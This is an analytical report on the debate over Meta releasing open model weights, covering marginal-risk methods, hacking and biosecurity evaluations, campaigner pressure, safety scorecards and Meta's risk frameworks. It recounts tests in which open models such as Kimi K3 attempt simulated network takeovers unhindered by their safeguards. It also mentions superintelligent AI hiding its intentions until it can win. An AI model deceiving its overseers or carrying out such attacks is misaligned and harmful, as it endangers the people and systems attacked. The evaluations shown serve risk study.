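On deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors who have less. Andrea Miotti of Control AI answered that a defender must succeed every time while an attacker has to succeed only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that some large actors are themselves malevolent, and that countries with new institutions and few resources would be much less able to defend themselves than the United States. Zuckerberg's argument is plausible where defence consists mostly of computing, as when a company scans its own software for flaws, but more computing power does much less to protect people from a virus that is already spreading.

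Zuckerberg also had to justify making Meta's models available to China. He wrote that China was good at espionage and that most technology companies could not stop it from stealing their models. He argued that closed models would therefore end up with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small businesses went without. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's "solution is to just give it to them for free". That does not fully answer the argument, because if China would get the models anyway, keeping them closed would hurt honest users without hindering China. But the argument applies only to thieves as skilled as a government, and a small terrorist group that probably cannot steal a model from Meta's servers can still download a released one.

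### How to measure marginal risk

Both sides could tell convincing stories about harm or benefit, so researchers looked for a way to use evidence to compare them. Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring the marginal risk of open models. They divided the analysis into six steps and tried it on the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

An analyst first identifies the threat, which here comes from individual hackers, small groups and states. The analyst next describes the risk without open models, which was already considerable because an attacker needs only one flaw and free programs for finding flaws had existed for years. The analyst then looks at existing defences. Companies use the same programs to find and repair their own flaws, pay outsiders who report them, and layer their protection so that one failure does not expose everything.

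The analyst asks what open models add only in the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models in this way. In the fifth step, the analyst asks how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Kapoor and colleagues thought that language models would help defenders too, particularly since defenders have better access to their own systems. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. Here, they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

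The method did not always favour release. For fake sexual images of real people, the paper found a considerable marginal risk. Users had adapted open image generators to depict particular individuals, the programs could run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and victims had already suffered. The paper also judged six of the seven earlier misuse studies it examined to be incomplete.

One of these was a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group. They argued that as models grew more capable, some would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and suggested more limited ways of sharing them. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in the report's discussion of cyberattacks, though they stressed that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily wrong. The two groups disagreed less than they seemed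 to, because Seger's group was concerned with models that did not exist yet, and nobody could have measured how much risk those would add.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, faced the same lack of evidence in a report that President Biden had ordered. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks, and prepare to act if they grew. This was reasonable for the models of 2024, but monitoring can reveal that a released model is dangerous only when it is too late to withdraw it.

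Judging releases by marginal risk has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open model makes an attacker 10% more effective than the last. Each developer can truthfully claim to have added little, yet after ten releases the attacker is about 2.6 times as effective as before. Kapoor and colleagues also excluded AI takeover, one of the safety community's greatest fears, from their analysis. They acknowledged that their method could not account for dangers nobody had thought of. The method also did not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

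### What followed the release of Llama

The weights of the first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, which provided an early test of whether releasing weights is dangerous. Guzman cites Vice's observation that no major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before. Some advocates of open research hoped the leak would push developers to create better safeguards. Meta said it would continue its open research, and in July it released the weights of Llama 2 itself. Kapoor and colleagues later cited the leak as evidence that a developer can hardly enforce limits on who uses its weights.

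In the best-known misuse of Llama, reported in 2024, Chinese researchers used it to build an AI model for military purposes. Meta's usage policy prohibited military use, but the researchers did not need Meta's permission to run a model they already had. The case supports Chaudhry's warning, made in July 2024, that authoritarian states would put Llama to their own uses. It does not show that the Chinese military gained anything important, because the military could have used other models or trained its own. In December 2024 a Fortune journalist asked Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice-president, about the safety of open models. According to Hays (2024), in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’*, he did not address the question and talked about the benefits of openness.

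People have done more serious harm with open image generators, using them to make the fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues describe. Llama was not involved. Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to Llama, though Meta released several generations of it and people all over the world downloaded them.

Defenders of open weights can fairly ask critics to take this into account, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A critic who believed in 2023 that Llama added a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year would have put the chance of getting through three years without one at about 99.7%. Someone who thought Llama was completely safe would have put it at 100%. Three quiet years barely help to decide between these two views, yet the difference matters a great deal, because a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a million deaths averages out to a thousand deaths a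 year. The quiet years are strong evidence only against the views of people who expected a disaster soon.

Another simple explanation for the absence of a catastrophe is that early models were not much help to an attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two studies of models from that period. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found that, compared with internet access, it made their work on biological threats at most slightly more accurate, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so these results suggest that Meta was right about the immediate danger of its first models, but they cannot show that releasing a much better one would be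 safe.

### The 2026 letter and the evidence on hacking

The argument revived in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that this prompted Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the US government not to restrict open weights. Meta signed it, as did Google and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by early August.

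The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also wrote that closed models are not inherently safe, since intruders can break into them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If a whole economy relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure.

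Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never called for a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that evidence would settle the question.

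UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, had already placed K3 well below the best closed models at hacking. The testers used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model, and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

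Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. In those tests, K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models during long attacks, but it did not turn its research on software flaws into a proven break-in.

AISI had not yet tested K3 for its own study, which measured how far other open models trailed the closed ones. It found that the best of these open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. These prices weaken Zuckerberg's argument that defenders can rely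 on having more computing power, because an attacker can now afford many attempts.

These results also bear on the 2024 finding by Kapoor and colleagues that open models added little to the risk of hacking. They had assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. So far defenders have, but largely because the strongest models are closed. The letter's signatories are right that many defenders need open models, for example organisations that cannot send their code to another company. But if developers immediately released their best models openly, attackers would get them on the same day as everyone else, and defenders would lose the time they now have to prepare.

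### Moonshot removes hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to make its new open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous before releasing it. The model had become steadily better at hacking as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming exercises. It also had a version trained without these cuts, so it could compare the two.

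The test required a model to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of what makes a model good at programming probably also makes it good at breaking programs, which would explain why removing the security data had so little effect.

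AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of avoiding open releases that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said K3.1 Pro met this standard because it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also reported that K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. If that is right, K3.1 Pro gave hackers little they could not already download.

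The comparison with closed models is less convincing. Monitoring and filters may keep a criminal from using all of a closed model's skill, which would make an open model with the same score more dangerous in practice. Moonshot's principle also sets no upper limit, so it would allow open models to become as good at hacking as closed ones ever do, as long as they got there later.

Still, Moonshot measured a dangerous skill, reduced it somewhat and published the result, and critics could ask Meta to do the same. The method may work better in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that only a small part of biological knowledge needs to be kept secure, such as how to turn an organism into a weapon. A developer might be able to leave that out without making the model much worse at ordinary biology.

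### The evidence on biological weapons

Language models now contain far more knowledge of biology than they did when Meta released Llama 2. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a test of specialised questions about virology laboratory problems. The best model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

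Making a pathogen is much harder than answering questions on a computer, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and manual skill acquired through practice. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that access to information might not be a major barrier to an attack. The newer studies weaken the claim that models add nothing to what people can find online, but they do not show that a novice could carry out the physical work.

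*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the marginal biological risk of releasing the Beam model. Beam's developers gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus. The novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 and did not know which. The developers concluded that neither model gave them material help. The trial is weak evidence that the models are safe, because it had few participants, one result was far out of line with the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It also shows how the standard for a release can shift, since once K3 was available to everyone, Beam's developers had to ask only whether their model was more dangerous than K3.

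Experiments with novices may also leave out the people who would benefit most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

Amodei considers biology the area where openness is most likely to favour attackers. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defending a population would take years at best. Nobody has shown that current open models can do this. If one could, giving defenders the same model, as the signatories propose, would be too slow.

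### Should critics wait for a warning?

Scott Alexander, a well-known writer in the AI safety community, is neutral in this dispute and explains why in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He says most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. He also sees value in open weights, because they let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms.

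Alexander thinks societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly after a small one, so campaigners should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late. In his view, this applies to a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He excludes hacking because he expects that if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments will ban those models long before the internet collapses.

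Bioterrorism worries him more. He takes comfort from Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, in which the median death toll is zero. He also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alert governments first. He concedes that AI might improve so quickly that nobody attempts an attack in between.

The median is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, which comes from the rare attack that succeeds. More seriously, a ban would not remove the models people had already downloaded. Alexander's approach works only if the model used in the first small attack is far weaker than one that could cause a catastrophe, and if governments act before anyone releases the stronger model. Governments could have little time to act when the best open models improve as much in three months as Moonshot's did at hacking.

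Alexander's judgement of the politics is more persuasive. He thinks supporters of open weights are so strong and so sure of their cause that opposing them now would use up all the community's political capital and still fail. This may be a good reason for campaigners to choose another target, but it does not make releasing a dangerous model safer.

### Does Meta's restraint still matter?

Meta had the most influence over open weights when open models were less dangerous than they later became. In July 2024 it claimed that its largest Llama 3.1 model was the first open model to reach the frontier of AI. If Meta had withheld that model, users would have had to wait for another company to release an equally good one. Two years later China dominated open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it claimed only that it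 had the most capable American open-weight model.

If Meta now withholds a model that is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hacker loses very little. Withholding a model matters when it is better than every open model at something dangerous. The model need not be Meta's best overall, since a model can be mediocre at programming but unusually good at biology. The SecureBio researchers warn that even the strongest safeguards on closed models give little practical security if a capable open model will answer the same questions. Meta could undo every other company's precautions by releasing such a model.

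Withholding a model's weights helps only until somebody else releases an equivalent model. AISI's figures suggest that open models match the best closed ones at hacking about four to seven months after the closed ones appear. Companies can find and repair many security flaws in that time. A delay of a few months would help much less against a biological threat if, as Amodei believes, preparing a defence takes years.

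Restraint would be more effective if other developers joined in. Moonshot's cuts show that a Chinese company will accept some limits on an open release, though these were modest and self-imposed. Amodei argues that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too. Without an international agreement, critics who persuade Meta to withhold a dangerous model can expect to delay public access to its capabilities by some months, and only if no comparable open model is already available.

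## How did campaigners and scorecards press Meta?

No US rule stopped Meta from publishing its models' weights, so people who thought the releases were dangerous had to persuade or embarrass the company. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office. Others scored AI companies and published the results, hoping that Meta would not want to rank near the bottom.

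### The protest of September 2023

Elmore called the protest for 4 p.m. on 29 September 2023, about ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2. She demanded that Meta stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take AI risks seriously, and accept responsibility for harm that its AI caused. Only the first demand was specific enough for anyone to check whether Meta had complied.

An advance notice of the event, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), gives Elmore's reasons. She said that Meta, unlike other leading developers, planned to keep releasing model weights, which could not be recalled once public. She attacked LeCun's confidence that good AI would defeat bad AI, calling the result a "Wild West". She wanted governments to require AI to be safe before it reaches the public, as they do with medicines and aircraft. Peter Park, an MIT AI safety researcher who supported the protest,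 spoke mostly about more immediate dangers. He said people were already using released models to make pornography of others without their consent, and he expected Llama 2 and its successors to help criminals and hostile states with fraud and propaganda.

The notice reads like a press release from the organisers. It shows that they got their case into a trade publication, but it appeared before the event, so it can't show how many people came or whether Meta replied.

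### Were the models "fundamentally unsafe"?

Elmore advertised the protest on forums the safety community uses, writing that Meta's frontier models were "fundamentally unsafe". Several readers who shared her aims objected. One argued that no existing model was dangerous on anything near the scale that worried safety researchers, and that the Llama releases so far would probably do more good than harm. This reader wanted her to attack Meta's policy of releasing weights instead, because of what later models might be able to do. Otherwise, the reader argued, people who proposed laws against extinction risks five or ten years later would have to answer for her false alarms.

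Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later releases would be worse. A supporter with experience of animal welfare campaigns thought the public would miss the distinction and remember only that Meta's AI work was bad. In those campaigns, protests with vague slogans had helped win quite detailed policies, and precise wording had mattered more when campaigners negotiated with companies or drafted laws. The supporter also hoped to ally with people who cared about present harms, including the use of creative work without permission.

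Elmore could easily have met the objection to her wording. According to the headline of the insideHPC notice, the protesters said that *sharing* model weights is fundamentally unsafe, which is a criticism of the policy and does not depend on Llama 2 itself being dangerous.

Elmore's post also said that anyone could remove the safety measures from Meta's models. A reader pointed out that Meta had released a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training. Elmore had not known this and said she would adjust her wording. The correction helped her case, because people who wanted a model without safeguards could use the base version.

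The sharpest disagreement was over open source. An early version of the announcement accused Meta of trading on the open-source community's goodwill, and cited the Open Source Initiative's view that Llama was not open source. Elmore said that people trust the term because of its history in software, but that weights are not software and Meta's licence arguably restricted competition. Critics replied that she was blaming Meta for not being open enough at a protest that asked it to be less open. Lifting the licence restrictions would have met this complaint but made proliferation worse. Elmore admitted that the point might be too subtle for a protest, and removed it where she could.

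Some readers thought Elmore had picked the wrong target, because giving a product away looks generous and a protest against it could make companies with closed, more advanced models look responsible by comparison. She answered that the open-source dispute mattered to people in technology, while the wider public wanted AI to slow down. But she had already found the danger of releasing weights harder to explain than she expected. Before the protest, she was planning to devote her next several events to calling for a pause, which people could support for many reasons.

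### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who feared that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, put more detailed pressure on AI companies through a website he ran without funding or an organisation behind it. He introduced the site in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). He listed things that AI companies could do to reduce extreme risks, looked for public evidence that they were doing them, and gave each company a percentage score. He scored companies against his list rather than against one another, so they could all score badly.

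By July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) had seven categories. Stein-Perlman weighted them by how much they mattered for safety and how informative the evidence was.

| Category | Weight | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 1% | 44% |
| Preventing models from scheming against their developers | 21% | 2% | 3% |
| Doing and supporting safety research | 14% | 28% | 68% |
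| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security threats | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 0% | 35% |
| Planning for dangerous AI | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| **Overall** | | **5%** | **27%** |

Google DeepMind scored 21% and OpenAI 17%. xAI and Microsoft, with 3% each, and DeepSeek, with 1%, scored below Meta. Safety research accounted for about 85% of Meta's score. That category also rewarded companies for giving outside researchers deep access to their models, which anyone who downloads a model's weights has. Some of Meta's points may therefore have come from releasing its weights, which the protesters wanted it to stop doing.

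Stein-Perlman warned that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls and that he stood by his words more than his numbers, so Meta's two-point lead over xAI means little. The gap between Meta and Anthropic is more informative, because Anthropic scored higher in every category and no change in the weights could have put Meta ahead.

People in the safety community had criticised the site when it launched. One, whose organisation co-sponsored a California bill on AI safety, thought it focused too much on AI escaping human control and too little on biological weapons. The critic also said it penalised companies for open release even though this was not clearly harmful, ignored dozens of alignment papers by Meta, and was too eccentric to create social pressure. Another reader pointed out that a company with an excellent process for assessing risk should not lose points just for releasing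 a model that passed. Stein-Perlman agreed that this part of the scoring was flawed. He later reorganised the categories, but anyone who disagreed with his view of the risks could still dismiss the total scores.

Stein-Perlman had little hope of moving companies through publicity. When asked at the launch how the project was supposed to work, he said that its original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised some weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it. He launched it mainly to find out from readers whether to continue. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, he later published a list of requests for Anthropic because it was the company "most likely to listen to me". A reader who apparently worked there replied that colleagues had seen the list. Stein-Perlman thought that a list for any other company would have been longer, which suggests that he had more to ask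 of the companies he considered less likely to listen.

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced on the site that he was no longer maintaining it, but might return to it or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason there. He now describes his work as research on priorities for philanthropy focused on the long-term future. He may have been disappointed in the scorecard, or he may simply have found something he considered more useful.

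### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, which had staff, well-known experts and press contacts, published its first AI Safety Index on 11 December 2024 and has issued three more editions since. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) describes the index's purpose as creating reputational pressure to counteract the rewards companies get for putting profit before safety.

For each edition, the institute's staff choose a set of indicators and gather evidence on every company from its own publications, news reports, outside tests and a questionnaire. They organise the evidence into grading sheets, which they publish. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six domains:

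- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, protection of users' privacy, and how well a model's safeguards resist tampering.
- **Safety frameworks:** how well the company's framework identifies and manages severe risks.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that equals or surpasses people.
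- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and the company's stance on regulation.

The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. They are supposed to grade against an absolute standard, so a company should not get a B just for being better than its rivals. The institute averages their grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and a company has to reach a grade's full value to receive it, so a D+ requires at least 1.3.

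### Meta's grades

| Edition | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Rank | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F | 0.65 | F | 6th of 6 | 42 | 7 |
| July 2025 | D | 1.06 | F | 5th of 7 | 34 | 6 |
| December 2025 | D | 1.10 | F | 6th of 8 | 35 | 8 |
| July 2026 | D+ | 1.32 | F | 4th of 9 | 37 | 7 |

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) ranked Meta last. The reviewers acknowledged that Meta tested models for some dangerous capabilities before release, but said it had not addressed autonomy, scheming or persuasion. They also criticised its open weights. Meta got an F for safety frameworks because it had not published one, despite promising to at an international summit in Seoul earlier that year.

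The press noticed the scorecard, as Stein-Perlman had once hoped it would notice his site. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) lists coverage by outlets including CNBC, Fortune and Tom's Guide, whose headline began "Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard". Meta missed a D- by only 0.05. The institute lowered the transparency score by one grade step for any company that did not engage with its 85-question questionnaire, and Meta had only pointed the institute to material that was already public. A grade step in one domain is worth about 0.06 in the overall score, so if Meta received the penalty, fuller answers might have raised its grade to a D-.

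Meta rose to a D in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). By then it had published its Frontier AI Framework, and its grade for safety frameworks went from F to D+. That improvement accounts for at least 0.16 of the 0.41 points it gained. Meta had promised the framework in Seoul before the index existed, so the index cannot have been the original reason for it.

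Meta's score barely moved in the next edition of the index, but it fell a place because the Chinese company Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai, rose from 0.62 to 1.12. Five of the eight companies answered the questionnaire for that edition. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that Meta was the only American company that didn't answer. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told Kulp that the industry was nevertheless taking the index more seriously.

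Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Meta did answer in 2026, while xAI, which had answered before, did not. Meta's grade rose to a D+, with better marks for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Its mark for current harms fell from D+ to D-, but the two marks are not fully comparable because the institute had added indicators on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military uses of their AI. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it does not include Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October.

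Meta's reply to the survey is the clearest case of the company doing something the institute had asked for. It is a small step, because a company can answer questions without making any model safer, and the index does not explain why Meta changed its mind.

### What the grades measure

Meta rose from sixth place in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026 because xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, fell to 0.65 and 0.88. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10. The overall score is therefore a better guide to Meta's progress than its rank, though an imperfect one, because the indicators and reviewers kept changing. Meta's largest rise in score came between the edition with 42 indicators and Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), which had 34.

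Some of the indicators measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its aims. One of the ten under information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Meta's information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+ in 2026, which added about 0.1 to its overall score, nearly half of its total gain of 0.22. The survey was probably only part of the reason, as the reviewers also considered nine other indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute had recruited people to sign that statement. Meta's AI division exists to build superintelligence, so it could hardly sign without abandoning its purpose. With equal weights, this indicator would count for only a sixtieth of the overall score, so it would bias the result only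 slightly.

Meta's score fell, however, on a different scorecard, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers what companies disclose about their models. Stanford (2025) reported that Meta had dropped from 60 to 31 out of 100 in a year. Stanford had changed its criteria, and the average score also fell, from 58 to 40, but Meta's drop was much larger. The two scorecards' results are compatible, because a company can publish a better policy on catastrophic risk while revealing less about how it builds its models. Together, though, they make it hard to say that Meta's safety record simply improved.

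All these scorecards depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little. For instance, it does not grade spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely reveal it. A company with a well-written policy may therefore outscore one that engineers its systems more carefully.

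The scorecards share some sources, so their similar results are weaker confirmation than they seem. The Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research to prepare its grading sheets. It took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates those frameworks itself. An omission in either source could affect several ratings of Meta.

### The reviewers

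Tegmark invited the first panel, which included Bengio and Russell, who had both argued against LeCun in public. Russell, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur have served on all four panels. Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed, and Revanur founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the 2026 grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

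The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and that they have no conflicts of interest. They may well have no financial conflicts, but someone with LeCun's opinions would not fail a company for lacking a plan against a danger he considers imaginary. Outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers' opinions affected Meta's score, because their individual grades are confidential.

Without the existential safety domain, Meta's average for the other five domains in July 2026 would be about 1.4 to 1.6, still a D+. Its low grade therefore does not depend on the domain where the reviewers' views are most controversial. Their fear of extinction could also have made them stricter about testing or frameworks, but the same panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and a B+ for information sharing.

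Better grades would be evidence of the index's influence if Meta had adopted something the reviewers specifically asked for. One possible example is its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In 2024 the reviewers noted that these focused narrowly on privacy attacks, and the 2026 edition lists bounties that cover catastrophic risks among Meta's improvements. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had bounties for flaws in their models in 2024, so Meta could have been copying its competitors. The reviewers themselves linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

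Although Meta improved overall, the 2026 reviewers said that it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems came close to dangerous thresholds. Axios put this finding in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers counted Meta's new provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety, but judged those attempts "entirely inadequate" and gave Meta its fourth F in the domain.

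## What do Meta's risk frameworks promise, and what did critics find wrong?

The first AI Safety Index gave Meta a failing grade, partly because the company had no safety framework. Meta published one, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), and within days critics in the safety community were examining its wording. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Comparing the two texts shows which of the critics' objections Meta has met.

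### The disasters Meta wanted to prevent

Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the abilities a model would need to help cause them. It listed six catastrophic outcomes in February 2025:

- **Cyber 1:** AI breaks into a company's well-protected network from start to finish without human help.
- **Cyber 2:** AI finds and exploits critical, unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them.
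- **Cyber 3:** AI runs long, elaborate scams that do widespread economic damage.
- **Chemical and biological 1:** People with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.
- **Chemical and biological 2:** Highly skilled people obtain biological weapons as destructive as the worst known ones.
- **Chemical and biological 3:** Highly skilled people develop destructive biological weapons with new properties.

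Each outcome had one or more threat scenarios, which described an essential part of how it could happen. In the scenario for Cyber 2, AI finds flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge on the black market. Meta also listed "enabling capabilities" for each scenario. To help unskilled people make a known weapon, for example, a model would need doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant speciality and the ability to explain it to a layperson.

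An outcome had to meet four criteria to get on the list. Meta had to be able to describe a plausible route to it and simulate part of that route. The harm had to be catastrophic. It had to be "net new", meaning people could not already cause it on that scale or at that cost with existing tools. Finally, the harm had to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Meta then set three risk levels.

| Level | What the model could do | Who could use it inside Meta | What Meta would do |
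|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help towards a threat scenario | Depends on the release plan | Release it |
| High | Give significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | A core research team | Withhold it and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enable a scenario, in a way Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment | A small number of experts | Stop development |

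### One model, several possible decisions

Suppose Meta is training a model and plans to release its weights. (This example is invented, but its steps are those of the 2025 framework.) Staff first choose a reference class, a set of comparable models from Meta and its rivals, to predict what the new model will be able to do. They then test an early version. It answers biology questions like a specialist but cannot interpret photographs of laboratory results. That ability is one of the enabling capabilities for a scenario in which small groups carry out complex laboratory work. The first round of tests checks whether the model has *all* the enabling capabilities for a scenario. This model lacks one, so Meta continues training.

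A later version can interpret the photographs. Meta then runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing resources. Of 100 novices with the model, 30 write a workable plan, compared with 10 of 100 without it. Meta had set no numerical threshold for significant uplift, so a group of experts reviews the evidence and concludes that the risk is high, and senior managers approve that conclusion. Only the core research team may use the model, and Meta cannot release it until the risk falls to moderate.

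Filters and training to refuse might reduce the risk enough for a model on Meta's own servers, but anyone could strip them from a downloaded copy. Because Meta had promised to judge risk according to the planned form of release, its researchers would have to remove the dangerous knowledge itself or keep the model closed. A "leadership team" could approve the release once new tests put the risk at moderate.

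Meta's decision about the same model could change if a rival released one first, because Meta counted existing AI models among the resources available to the comparison group. If the rival's model were nearly as good, perhaps 27 of the 100 people in that group would succeed. The advantage of Meta's model would shrink from 20 percentage points to 3, and Meta could rate the risk moderate and release the model.

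If a model uniquely enabled a whole threat scenario, Meta would pause development and check whether anything else still stood in an attacker's way, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials. If so, Meta would add that obstacle to the framework as a new threat scenario and test the model again, and the risk rating could fall to "high". If not, Meta would keep development paused until it found adequate mitigations.

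### What critics praised

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, did not give Meta the benefit of the doubt, but thought any published policy was better than silence because people could argue about it. He welcomed the promise to stop development. He considered the section on hacking a good-faith effort, and liked that Meta had no "low" risk level, so every frontier model was rated at least moderate risk. He was pleasantly surprised that Meta's testing would take into account how it planned to release a model and what software people might add to make the model more capable.

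In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for openness. It also approved of Meta considering both governments and private groups as possible attackers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, took the framework to mean mostly that Meta would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and would protect such a model fairly well against misuse if it offered access through an API. If he was right, Meta had accepted a good part of what the protesters outside its office had asked for in 2023.

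### The word "uniquely"

All three critics thought the framework had loopholes, and the largest was the test for critical risk. The Center for AI Policy could not tell whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. Meta's glossary covers at least the first case, because it defined a model as critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each had a model that could guide someone through an attack, neither would be unique, so Meta's would not be critical.

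Mowshowitz feared that Meta would point to a danger in a rival's closed model to justify releasing an equally dangerous open one. Stein-Perlman found the same problem in the uplift studies, where the comparison group has access to existing AI models.

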